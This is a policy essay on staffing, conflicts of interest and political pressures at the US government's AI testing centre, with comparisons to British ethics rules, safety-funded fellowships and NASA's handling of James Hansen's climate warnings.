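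They also complained about procedure. One source alleged that NIST had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff. The decision reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, although the post was not a political one. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had already complained that NIST had not announced a competition for research grants linked to the new institute. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism.

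VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge", all anonymous. It did not report whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the scale of the "internal crisis" it described is unclear. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not commented when the story appeared.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, disputed part of the criticism, calling Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden had assigned to the institute. He also defended fast hiring as necessary to meet Biden's deadlines. But he sympathised with the staff who were upset. NIST's scientists were used to careful measurement, and the government was now asking them to evaluate "hypothetical risks". VentureBeat reported only threats to resign,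 and no resignation over the appointment seems to have become public.

Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April 2024. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, named Christiano head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people want, and had helped to pioneer a standard method of training them on human feedback. He was also one of very few people who had already done this kind of testing, having started one of the first projects to test companies' models from outside, which later became the evaluator METR.

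He was also openly pessimistic. The year before his appointment, he told a podcast host that the chance of AI ending in doom was "50/50" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). That is far above the 5 per cent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although "doom" is a looser term than the survey used.

The institute went on to do fairly conventional work. In its first year it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). It published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, described NIST's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies. Christiano was still head of AI safety that July, eighteen months into Trump's second term, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration disliked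 much of Biden's AI policy but had evidently found Christiano worth keeping, though none of this proves that his tests were accurate.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

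Reporters disagree about what happened in between. Mitchell (2026) gave a version close to the department's own in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, later summarised a Washington Post report, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gave a similar account.

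| Account | Burns's position | Who acted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Still in onboarding | Commerce Department | It chose "a different direction" |
| Transformer | Four days into the job | White House | Partly antipathy to Anthropic |
| MeriTalk | Director, asked to resign | Not stated | White House realised he had worked for Anthropic |
| Straight Arrow News | Director for four days | Trump administration | Ties to Anthropic |
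| ABC News | Hired, then fired within days | Not stated | None |

The accounts conflict less than they appear to, since someone four days into a job may well still be in onboarding. Burns had probably started. A note on Mitchell's story acknowledges that it originally said Burns would leave the centre, which suggests he had joined. The number of outlets reporting a dismissal is weaker evidence, because some relied on the Post.

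The disagreement is over who made the decision and why. The reports that blame Burns's link to Anthropic rely largely on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety work. But the explanation fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and gave no alternative explanation. If the White House did learn of his work at Anthropic only after he was hired, whoever checked his background had overlooked his most recent job.

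None of these accounts includes a claim that Burns was too frightened of AI. The administration kept Christiano, who had put the chance of doom at 50%, and dropped Burns, so a researcher's former employer apparently mattered more to it than his forecasts. It did not object to AI companies in general, since both men had worked at OpenAI.

A supporter of responsiveness could argue that the director deals with the White House and every major developer, so a president in a bitter dispute with one of those companies might reasonably want someone else in charge. That argument is about trust, though, and would apply however honest Burns was. If the worry was that he would be lenient with his old colleagues, conflict-of-interest law offers narrower remedies, such as recusal from work on Anthropic's models.

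### Chris Fall's three months

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but when the department announced Fall as the "next Director" in April, it said he would bring the scientific leadership the centre needed and did not mention a short stay. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary in August to ask why both directors had left. Khanna (2026) says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him, but the news reports support only the resignation.

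Fall had served Trump before and had no reported ties to the AI safety community, yet he lasted only three months. The centre's safety-community hires therefore can't fully explain its problems in 2026.

Part of the problem may have been that the job carried little influence. An evaluator afraid of being ignored would find that more discouraging than a hostile director. Transformer reports that when the government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, Fall was briefed on what the models could do and his staff seem to have tested one of them days beforehand, but a struggle among the president's advisers decided the matter. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later.

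### The order to stop publishing

In May, before Fall left, the centre removed details of its new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

In June administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources said the pause would last while the government carried out an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, and that officials were increasingly worried about people using models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The White House replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

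Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. The June order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

Senator Budd accepted the need to protect critical systems but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He pointed out that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, it was supposed to study these and publish its findings as appropriate. The fear of helping attackers doesn't explain that omission well, because reporting that a chatbot repeats the Communist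 Party's position on Taiwan wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

Despite the pause, NIST in July posted a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the US centre and UK AISI. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials therefore seem to have been choosing what to release rather than withholding everything. Selective release is harder for outsiders to judge, since they don't know what the unpublished reports contain.

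Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials ordered the pause because they distrusted the staff's beliefs. But the pause makes those beliefs matter more, because sceptics cannot check the centre's reports for exaggeration unless it publishes them.

### Reporting to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to White House science office head Michael Kratsios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. The November report that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office may describe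 the same arrangement or a looser version. The two former officials behind that report stayed anonymous to protect people who still worked at the centre.

The case for the move is mostly that it would give the centre more influence. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to where the government makes AI decisions. The episode over Anthropic's models in June supports this, since test results are of little use if they don't reach the people making the decisions. ABC News also reports the view that a closer relationship with Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

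Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The critics give no example of an altered result, but their worry is plausible because Cairncross had reportedly already helped stop the centre from publishing.

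The informality is probably a bigger problem than the White House's involvement. An elected president is entitled to hear from the government's AI testers and to reject their advice. But if an aide phones an evaluator and asks her to reconsider the word "dangerous", there may be no record of who changed the report. If the centre completed and filed each result before the White House commented on it, the government could get most of the benefit of closer contact with less of the risk. Anyone with the right clearance could then compare the filed version with any later one.

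### Beliefs, ties and the way someone was hired

Critics of Christiano and Burns raised three objections that people often treat as one. The first is that a person's beliefs will distort his work, as NIST staff reportedly feared with Christiano. The second is that his ties will distort his work or make him unacceptable to the current leadership, as with Burns. The third is that the agency hired him unfairly.

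A NIST scientist could have thought Christiano was the best tester in the country and still resented how he got the job. Raimondo's statement that the new leaders were "the best in their fields" would not have satisfied that scientist, but a record of how the agency advertised the post, whom else it considered and who made the decision would help. Conversely, a fair competition might select someone whose fears influence his results.

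The complaint about hiring has come up elsewhere in the US government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that one of Biden's technology advisers used a little-known law to hire staff, and that both he and they had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. These people worked at the White House, not the centre, so the story is not evidence about Christiano. But it shows why unusual hiring routes attract suspicion in a small field, even when a regulator has approved them, as at UK AISI.

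Burns's supporters faced a different difficulty, which was that he had worked for Anthropic. Showing that he was highly skilled, held moderate views and had won the post fairly would not have changed that.

### How to tell whether beliefs have biased a test

An objection to someone's beliefs is the easiest of the three to test, because any bias should show up in the results. In a hypothetical experiment, 50 novices try to plan the production of a toxin with an AI model's help, and another 50 try with only a search engine. Ten people in the first group clearly succeed, as do four in the second. Each group also has 15 borderline cases, such as a plan with one vague step, so the result depends on how the scorer judges them.

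| Treatment of borderline cases | Success with the model | Success without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts none as successes | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Counts all as successes | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Counts them only when the novice used the model | 50% | 8% | 42 points |

A strict scorer and a lenient one find the same gap between novices who used the model and those who didn't, so neither makes the model look more dangerous. A scorer who is lenient only where she expects danger more than triples that gap, perhaps without noticing. The remedy is to hide from her which novices used the model. Leniency would still matter a little, because real groups will rarely have equal numbers of borderline cases, but she could no longer apply it to only one group.

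Outsiders can check for biased scoring afterwards by rescoring the original recordings. If the centre reported a gap of 42 points and several independent scorers found about 12, that would be strong evidence of bias. It would not show that fear of AI caused it, because the scorer might have been careless or eager to please a superior. To attribute the bias to beliefs about AI, investigators would need many such tests in which the more worried scorers consistently found more danger in the same recordings.

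Preregistration means that the team writes down its methods before the test, including how many attempts the model gets and what counts as success, so that readers can compare the plan with the report. This exposes an evaluator who keeps giving the model extra attempts until it does something alarming. It doesn't stop an evaluator from setting an absurdly low threshold for "dangerous" at the start, but it lets others see that threshold and dispute it.

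UK AISI is an imperfect comparison for the US centre, though the two bodies examine many of the same models. Their July assessment of Kimi K3 was joint, so it can't serve as an independent check. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. If the American staff were exaggerating danger, one might have expected the opposite. But UK AISI had far more money and more than three times the staff, and the companies chose what to include. Agreement between the two bodies would be only modest reassurance, because both recruit from the AI safety community and could share its blind spots.

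In June, Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so while its models were under export controls. If the statement is accurate, it counts against the idea that a testing team with a pessimist in charge of AI safety will always find danger. But someone worried about officials' ties rather than their beliefs might see a favour to a company with many friends in the AI safety community. The centre's critical reports on Chinese models are equally ambiguous evidence, because they were what the administration wanted to hear.

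Nobody who complained about Christiano or Burns pointed to a rescored test, a broken preregistration or a suspicious difference from British results. The charge of bias is therefore unproven but not disproven, since bias can go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. Checking has become harder since the pause, because outsiders cannot rescore a test they don't know about.

The government could still check for bias in secret. The National Security Agency now has its own role in measuring models' hacking abilities, and its staff probably include fewer people from the AI safety community. If the agency and the centre tested the same model separately and exchanged results only at the end, officials would learn more about bias than they could from either man's CV. But comparing or rescoring results would cover only the tests that were run, and an evaluator's beliefs may have their largest effect earlier,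 when she decides whether to spend the month on toxins, hacking or models that escape human control.

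## Ties to AI developers and safety funders

US law usually treats a financial interest, but not a strong belief, as a reason to take an official off a matter. An official who tests a company's AI model while owning too many of the company's shares may be committing a crime, even if her results are correct. If she owns no shares, she may test the model even if she believes it could help to kill everyone. British rules make much the same distinction but set fewer fixed limits.

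### When a financial interest becomes a crime

The main American law is section 208 of the federal criminal code, which appears in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if it is wilful. Prosecutors don't have to show that the official took a bribe or changed a finding. They do have to show that:

- she took part "personally and substantially", for example by running a test, recommending a decision or closely supervising someone who did;
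- she was working on a "particular matter", meaning one focused on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them;
- the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on a financial interest;
- she knew about that interest.

The law covers an evaluator's own financial interests and those of her spouse, her minor children, any business partner, any organisation she serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. Couples in this field often work for different AI organisations, so an evaluator may have a conflict because of shares her husband earned.

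There is some doubt about whether AI testing meets two of these elements. A defence lawyer could argue that a voluntary test is not a particular matter because it isn't a lawsuit or a licence application. But the US centre tests models under agreements with named companies, and the regulations count a transaction between identified parties as a particular matter. The lawyer could also argue that a secret result can't affect a share price. That became harder to argue in June 2026, when the government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. According to the eCFR, the effect needs only to be a real possibility and can be of any size.

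Section 208 applies only to particular matters, so it does not cover an official's work on broad policy, such as a plan for AI's effect on the whole economy. Guidance for the few companies that build the most advanced models is probably a particular matter, because the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the law, gives a regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants as an example of one.

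### Anthropic shares before and after the listing

The Office of Government Ethics exempts some small holdings. Its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the main limit from $5,000 to $15,000. The limit covers the combined holdings of the official, her spouse and her minor children in all companies that are parties to a matter. The office can change the limit by regulation, so an official should check the current figure before relying on it.

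The exemption applies only to publicly traded securities. The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines company shares as publicly traded if they are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange. Anthropic's shares were not listed until 19 November 2026, when the company sold them to the public at $83 each. The table assumes that the limit is still $15,000 and that the evaluator's family has no other relevant holdings.

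| Holding | Value | May she test Anthropic's model without a waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 share, the day before the listing | No market price | No |
| 180 shares at $83 | $14,940 | Yes |
| 181 shares at $83 | $15,023 | No |
| 180 shares at $84 | $15,120 | No |

The listing therefore immediately made her position easier, although she stood to gain or lose just as much from Anthropic's success as before. There is some logic to this, because anyone can look up the value of a listed share and its owner can usually sell it in minutes.

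A small rise in the share price would put an official with 180 shares over the $15,000 limit, because her holding passes it once a share costs more than $83.33. When she knows this has happened, she must stand aside, get a waiver or sell the excess. The office suggests a standing order with a broker to sell whenever the holding passes the limit.

Other limits apply when Anthropic is not the company under test. If she is testing an OpenAI model, a result that hurts OpenAI might help Anthropic, but the effect is often too speculative to count. If the two companies' products compete directly enough for it to count, the 2009 regulations let her hold up to $25,000 of Anthropic stock, or 301 shares at the offer price. When she works on guidance that applies to all the leading developers, she may hold up to $25,000 in any one of them and $50,000 in total. She may own any amount of a diversified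 mutual fund, even one that holds Anthropic stock.

A former Anthropic employee may have stock options instead of shares. Those regulations define securities to include common stock, preferred stock and bonds, but not options, so the small-holding exemption probably wouldn't cover her options.

### Selling, standing aside or getting a waiver

The simplest remedy is to sell the holding. An agency can order an official to sell if she would otherwise have to recuse herself from work central to her job, and it normally gives her no more than 90 days. She may be able to defer the tax on her gains, but only if she gets a certificate before the sale.

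Selling her shares may still cost a researcher a great deal. With 10,000 Anthropic shares, she would have received $830,000 at the offer price. If the price later doubled, she would have given up another $830,000 by entering government, several years of a senior official's salary. Before a listing, she may have been unable to sell at all, since private companies often restrict share sales. Employees commonly have to wait some months after a listing too. A strict divestment rule would reassure the public but put off some of the people who know the most about the models.

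She could instead keep the shares and take no part in testing Anthropic's models. That may work in a large agency, but in a small testing body that deals with only a few important companies, it could exclude her from much of the work she was hired to do.

A waiver lets her keep the shares and still do the work. Before she takes part, she must disclose the interest to the official responsible for her appointment, and that official must decide in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect her work. Members of the public can ask for a copy of the decision. The government keeps her expertise, but it has to defend any favourable result she reports about a company in which she owns stock.

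### Past and future employers

An evaluator who has sold all her shares in a company may still have a conflict of interest if she used to work there. For one year after leaving a company, a federal employee has a "covered relationship" with it. If the company is a party to a matter and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she may not take part unless her agency authorises it. The US Department of Agriculture's guidance, *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, gives the example of an employee who left a company two months ago and has cut all financial ties with it, but may not recommend the winner of a contract for which it is competing.

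The agency can authorise her to take part if the government's need for her outweighs the likely doubts. It considers how much discretion she would have, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to find someone else. Her reputation for honesty is officially irrelevant, which is sensible because outsiders could not check it and nearly every agency would vouch for its own staff.

Under the one-year rule, Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, could have stayed on as director of the US centre and kept out of Anthropic's tests until the year was up. But a director who cannot deal with one of the leading developers is at a serious disadvantage.

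The rule would also weaken a testing team. Suppose a team of 12 includes three people from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of whom joined in the past year. If they all stand aside from testing their former employer's models, the team loses a quarter of its members for each company's tests, probably those who understand the models best. As a compromise, they could explain how a model works while others score the results, but the scorers might then depend on them to interpret anything unusual.

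A payment from a former employer extends an official's recusal to two years if it exceeds $10,000, falls outside the employer's normal pay and benefits programmes, and was made after the employer learned that she might enter government. Extra shares given only to departing staff who go to work for the government would count, but ordinary severance pay would not. The two years run from the date of the payment, and only the head of the agency, or someone with delegated authority, can waive the recusal.

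Future employers are a bigger risk for AI testers, because companies want to hire them. The regulations give the example of an auditor who is checking a contractor's accounts when a manager there asks whether he might like a job. Once he asks what the work would involve, he has begun "seeking employment" and must stop working on the audit. An evaluator who sends a similar reply to an AI company's recruiter would have to stop testing that company's models until one side ended the discussion. Posting her CV on a professional networking site doesn't count as seeking employment.

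Friendship is harder to write rules for. In another official example, a Defense Department employee is testing a jet engine, and his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. They have no covered relationship, but a reasonable person would probably question his impartiality. People in AI safety have often studied together, shared houses or worked on the same papers. If every friendship led to a recusal, an agency might have nobody left to run a test, so it has to reserve recusal for cases where a close friend has a real stake in the result.

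### The British rules

Britain relies more on managers' judgment. Under the Civil Service Management Code, officials must declare any shares or business interests that they could further through their work, including those of close family members, and must follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. They may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. The Code has no equivalent of the $15,000 limit, so UK AISI can let a specialist with a small holding work on other companies' models, but she can't tell in advance what her managers will allow.

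After an evaluator leaves the civil service, the Business Appointment Rules apply, normally for one year, or two if she held one of the most senior posts. An ordinary evaluator needs approval for a new job if, for example, she has had official dealings with the new employer or seen its competitors' confidential information. Anyone who tests several companies' unreleased models has probably done both. Her department can approve the job, make her wait before starting, or forbid her to lobby the government or use what she learned. In October 2025 the government closed the committee that advised on the most senior cases and gave its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission.

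A long wait before officials can return to industry would protect the companies' secrets and reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly, and someone who can't return for a year may decide not to enter government.

Section 207, the American law on later employment, permanently bars a former official from representing a company to the government on a specific matter she worked on. It doesn't generally stop her from taking a job at that company.

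### Officials with large investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner in his investment firm. He was a special government employee, limited to 130 days' work a year. Section 208 covers these employees too, and the White House gave him separate waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. In the waivers, it described large sales of his holdings and concluded that what remained was unlikely to affect his work.

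The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said that government service had cost him money. Both accounts of his finances could be true, since an investor can lose money by selling profitable assets and still own hundreds of stakes that would gain from light regulation. The number of investments is also a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, because many start-up stakes end up worthless.

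The official who grants a waiver may consider how large a holding is relative to a person's total wealth, so a wealthy investor could get a waiver for a stake worth many times the evaluator's 181 shares. This is a reasonable way to predict temptation, because $100,000 matters less to someone with $500 million. It is harder to justify to the public, who will see that the richer official kept more.

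Section 208 may also restrict a junior tester more than a presidential adviser, because it applies only to work on a "particular matter." Scoring one model counts as a particular matter, but advice that America should have few AI regulations of any kind may be too broad to count, even though it could affect far more money.

By June 2026 Sacks had left his White House role for the president's science and technology council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Members of official advisory committees can get a conflict-of-interest waiver on easier terms, because the appointing official may decide that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

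Britain was stricter with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic. When he became chair of the government's AI taskforce in 2023, the government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the most general AI models. Neither Hogarth nor Sacks was a career official. If a government required everyone like them to divest completely, it would get advice on AI with fewer conflicts of interest, but less of that advice would come from people who have financed the industry.

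### Salaries from a funder with a cause

An official can also depend on money from a funder who seeks no personal gain. Section 209 of the criminal code generally bars outsiders from paying or supplementing a federal employee's salary. But the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years, and the lending organisation may keep paying them.

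The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government, became the best-known example in AI. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then work for a year or two in a government office or a think tank. Most received a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates received $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay well below industry levels partly to attract people who would later accept a government salary.

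Horizon's first money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth senator, who was proposing licences for AI companies, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

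Politico wrote that the 1970 Act allows nonprofits to pay fellows in both Congress and agencies. But the Act is mainly about the executive branch, and fellows in senators' offices work under Congress's own ethics rules.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, objected to the use of an intermediary because he thought it could hide where the money came from. Open Philanthropy also had links to companies that might benefit from new rules. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he promised to put any returns into philanthropy.

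Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their views on AI risk and lets host offices decide what the fellows work on. Horizon also says it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 partly undercuts Zwetsloot's reply. In it, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

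Later placements suggest that Horizon was not working for one party. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also mentions two fellows who worked on export controls, a policy many effective altruists favour, and then received offers to stay in government. But someone close to the institute said the fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. This evidence does not show that any fellow changed a policy to please a donor.

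Conflict-of-interest law largely doesn't cover what worries the critics. If a fellow works at a federal agency while employed by Horizon, section 208 treats Horizon's financial interests as hers, so she couldn't help decide whether Horizon should receive a government grant. But Open Philanthropy isn't her employer, and wanting tighter rules on AI isn't a financial interest. A funder with a cause influences the government mainly by deciding which kinds of expert the government can afford, and it can do that without instructing any fellow.

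This money should be considered alongside the technology industry's spending on lobbying. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. A legislator without experts of her own would have to rely on those companies' lobbyists for technical explanations. But lobbyists don't work in her office or help draft her bills, and she knows who pays them.

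Stretton's rule would stop an AI fellow with AI safety funding from working on AI, the work the office wanted her for. A ban on outside salaries would also end older fellowships, such as those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Governments could pay for experts directly, as Britain does with its large allowances for technical staff. Zwetsloot himself wants permanent expertise inside government. Until legislators pay for it, though, a ban would leave some offices with nobody who understands AI.

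Disclosure has much smaller drawbacks. An office could publish which organisation pays each fellow, who funds that organisation and what the fellow works on. Some good candidates might still stay away because they don't want newspapers to portray them as agents of a billionaire.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Funders can also pay for research that officials rely on. In spring 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over both grants. He had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

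In October 2023 Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action due the following week. Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Matheny's remark is good evidence that RAND contributed to the order, but not that RAND wrote it or that the grants bought any part of it. As the head of a think tank, he had a reason to tell his staff that their work mattered. RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions and that Matheny had no financial interest as an Anthropic trustee. Still, a funder can shape a field without changing any conclusion, because $15 million spent on catastrophic risks produces more papers about them than about other problems,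 such as biased hiring software.

An agency could refuse to use research funded by groups with a cause, but in AI safety it would lose much of the available research. It would lose less by asking an economist or a civil liberties group to criticise the research before relying on it, though this takes time and needs people who understand the research well enough to find its faults.

### Why strong beliefs are not a conflict of interest

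The federal impartiality rule does not imply that employees should stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views", according to a note in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025). Employees have a covered relationship with an organisation if they run it, speak for it or spend significant time promoting its programmes, but not if they only donate or pay membership dues. An evaluator who donates to an AI safety charity could therefore help assess its application for a government contract, but if she chaired its fundraising drive she would have to stand aside or get authorisation.

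One practical reason for treating belief and interest differently is that an official can quickly sell her shares but can't give up an opinion at will. Another is that excluding people for their opinions would rule out many of those who know the subject best.

Courts limit how far some officials may prejudge a matter, and the limits depend on whether an agency is making a general rule or deciding a particular case.

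The leading case on disqualifying officials from rulemaking is *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979). Michael Pertschuk, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had publicly attacked television advertising aimed at children. When the commission considered restricting it, advertisers tried to remove him from the proceeding. A federal appeals court held that he could stay unless they showed clearly and convincingly that he had an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Rulemaking involves policy choices, and the court didn't expect officials to begin it without views.

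Officials who decide a particular case must meet a stricter standard. Paul Rand Dixon, an earlier FTC chair, gave a speech mocking advertisements much like those in a case then before him. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the same appeals court ruled that he should not have taken part in the case, because a disinterested observer might conclude that he had "in some measure" judged the facts and the law before hearing it.

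Lina Khan's time as FTC chair shows how the distinction works for someone with well-known views. Khan became known for a 2017 article criticising Amazon's power, and she later helped a congressional committee investigate the large technology companies. Within weeks of her appointment in 2021, Amazon and Facebook each asked for her to stand aside from matters involving them. Facebook argued that her vote to sue it was invalid because she had already decided that it had broken the law. In January 2022 a federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected that argument on the grounds that in voting to sue she was acting more like a prosecutor than a judge, and prosecutors may believe in their cases.

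Whether Khan should take part was a closer question when Facebook's parent company, Meta, tried to buy the virtual-reality company Within, because the FTC also began a case before its own administrative judge, which the commissioners might later have to decide. Khan had called for the government to block Meta's future acquisitions. The agency's ethics official found that her taking part would not breach the ethics rules but recommended that she stand aside to avoid an appearance of bias. Khan declined, and the other commissioners did not remove her. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the ethics official had owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Meta stock when giving this advice.

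The tests for prejudgment don't directly cover an evaluator at the US centre, who neither makes binding rules nor decides cases. They would matter if Congress required companies to get a licence before releasing advanced models. An official who had said that AI could kill everyone could still help write the licensing rules, as long as she was open to evidence. If she had said that a particular company's next model was too dangerous to release, she would probably have to stay out of the decision on the company's application. The agency could ask her to testify as an expert and let someone else decide, but it would then need a second person who understood the model well enough to judge her testimony.

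## What happened when government climate scientists spoke out

Government climate scientists have faced the evaluator's problem for decades. They studied a danger that grew while their leaders argued about it, and some of them spoke out publicly. Their experience offers some evidence on whether an official's warning does any good and what harm it does to her and her employer.

### James Hansen at NASA

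James Hansen ran the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a NASA climate laboratory in New York. According to Discover's *The Big Climate News*, the White House budget office under the first President Bush had altered Hansen's scientific testimony to weaken its conclusions.

In October 2004 Hansen told an audience in Iowa that the government was stopping scientists from speaking freely about global warming. He added that he intended to vote for John Kerry, the Democrat running against George W. Bush. NASA officials had discouraged him from giving the speech, so he travelled at his own expense. *Policy or Politics?*, a Space.com article, reports that he described himself as "a middle-of-the-road conservative" and said he would rather have voted for the Republican John McCain. But people who wanted to call him a partisan could now quote his remark about voting for Kerry.

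The main confrontation began on 6 December 2005, when Hansen told a scientific conference that two or three degrees of warming could raise sea level by 25 metres. He said the world could still prevent this by slowing the growth of emissions in the first quarter of the century. He had opened the talk by saying that these views were his own and not NASA's. The fullest account of what followed is the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008), for which investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and examined six computers.

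Two days after the speech, the public radio programme *On Point* asked to interview Hansen. George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee in NASA's headquarters press office, offered Hansen's superiors instead. When the programme insisted on Hansen, Deutsch refused the request. Another press officer warned Hansen's laboratory of "dire consequences" if he took part.

Meanwhile the laboratory had posted figures indicating that 2005 was the warmest year in a century. ABC broadcast a story about them on 15 December, and officials at headquarters were furious. Two senior press officials, David Mould and Dean Acosta, told the laboratory that it needed approval for interviews and web postings and must report its scientists' speeches. The temperature data came off the website for a day. Staff at another NASA centre understood that they were to monitor Hansen, but the head of its press office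 thought this wasn't their job, and no sustained monitoring took place.

The *New York Times* published Hansen's complaint on 29 January 2006, and WBUR's *On Point* broadcast its interview with him on 3 February (WBUR, 2006). Deutsch resigned that February. Deutsch's bosses had suggested that he refused the interview on his own initiative, but the inspector general's staff concluded that he was following orders. Acosta had denied receiving an email that recorded the instructions about Hansen, but the investigators found it on his computer.

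NASA's inspector general concluded that for more than a year the agency's press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in press releases and interviews. The office's edits also affected other environmental research. One scientist's draft said the 2005 ozone hole was the fifth largest on record, but the published version opened by calling it smaller than in previous years. The scientist then had to explain to reporters why the hole was shrinking, although his study had not found that it was.

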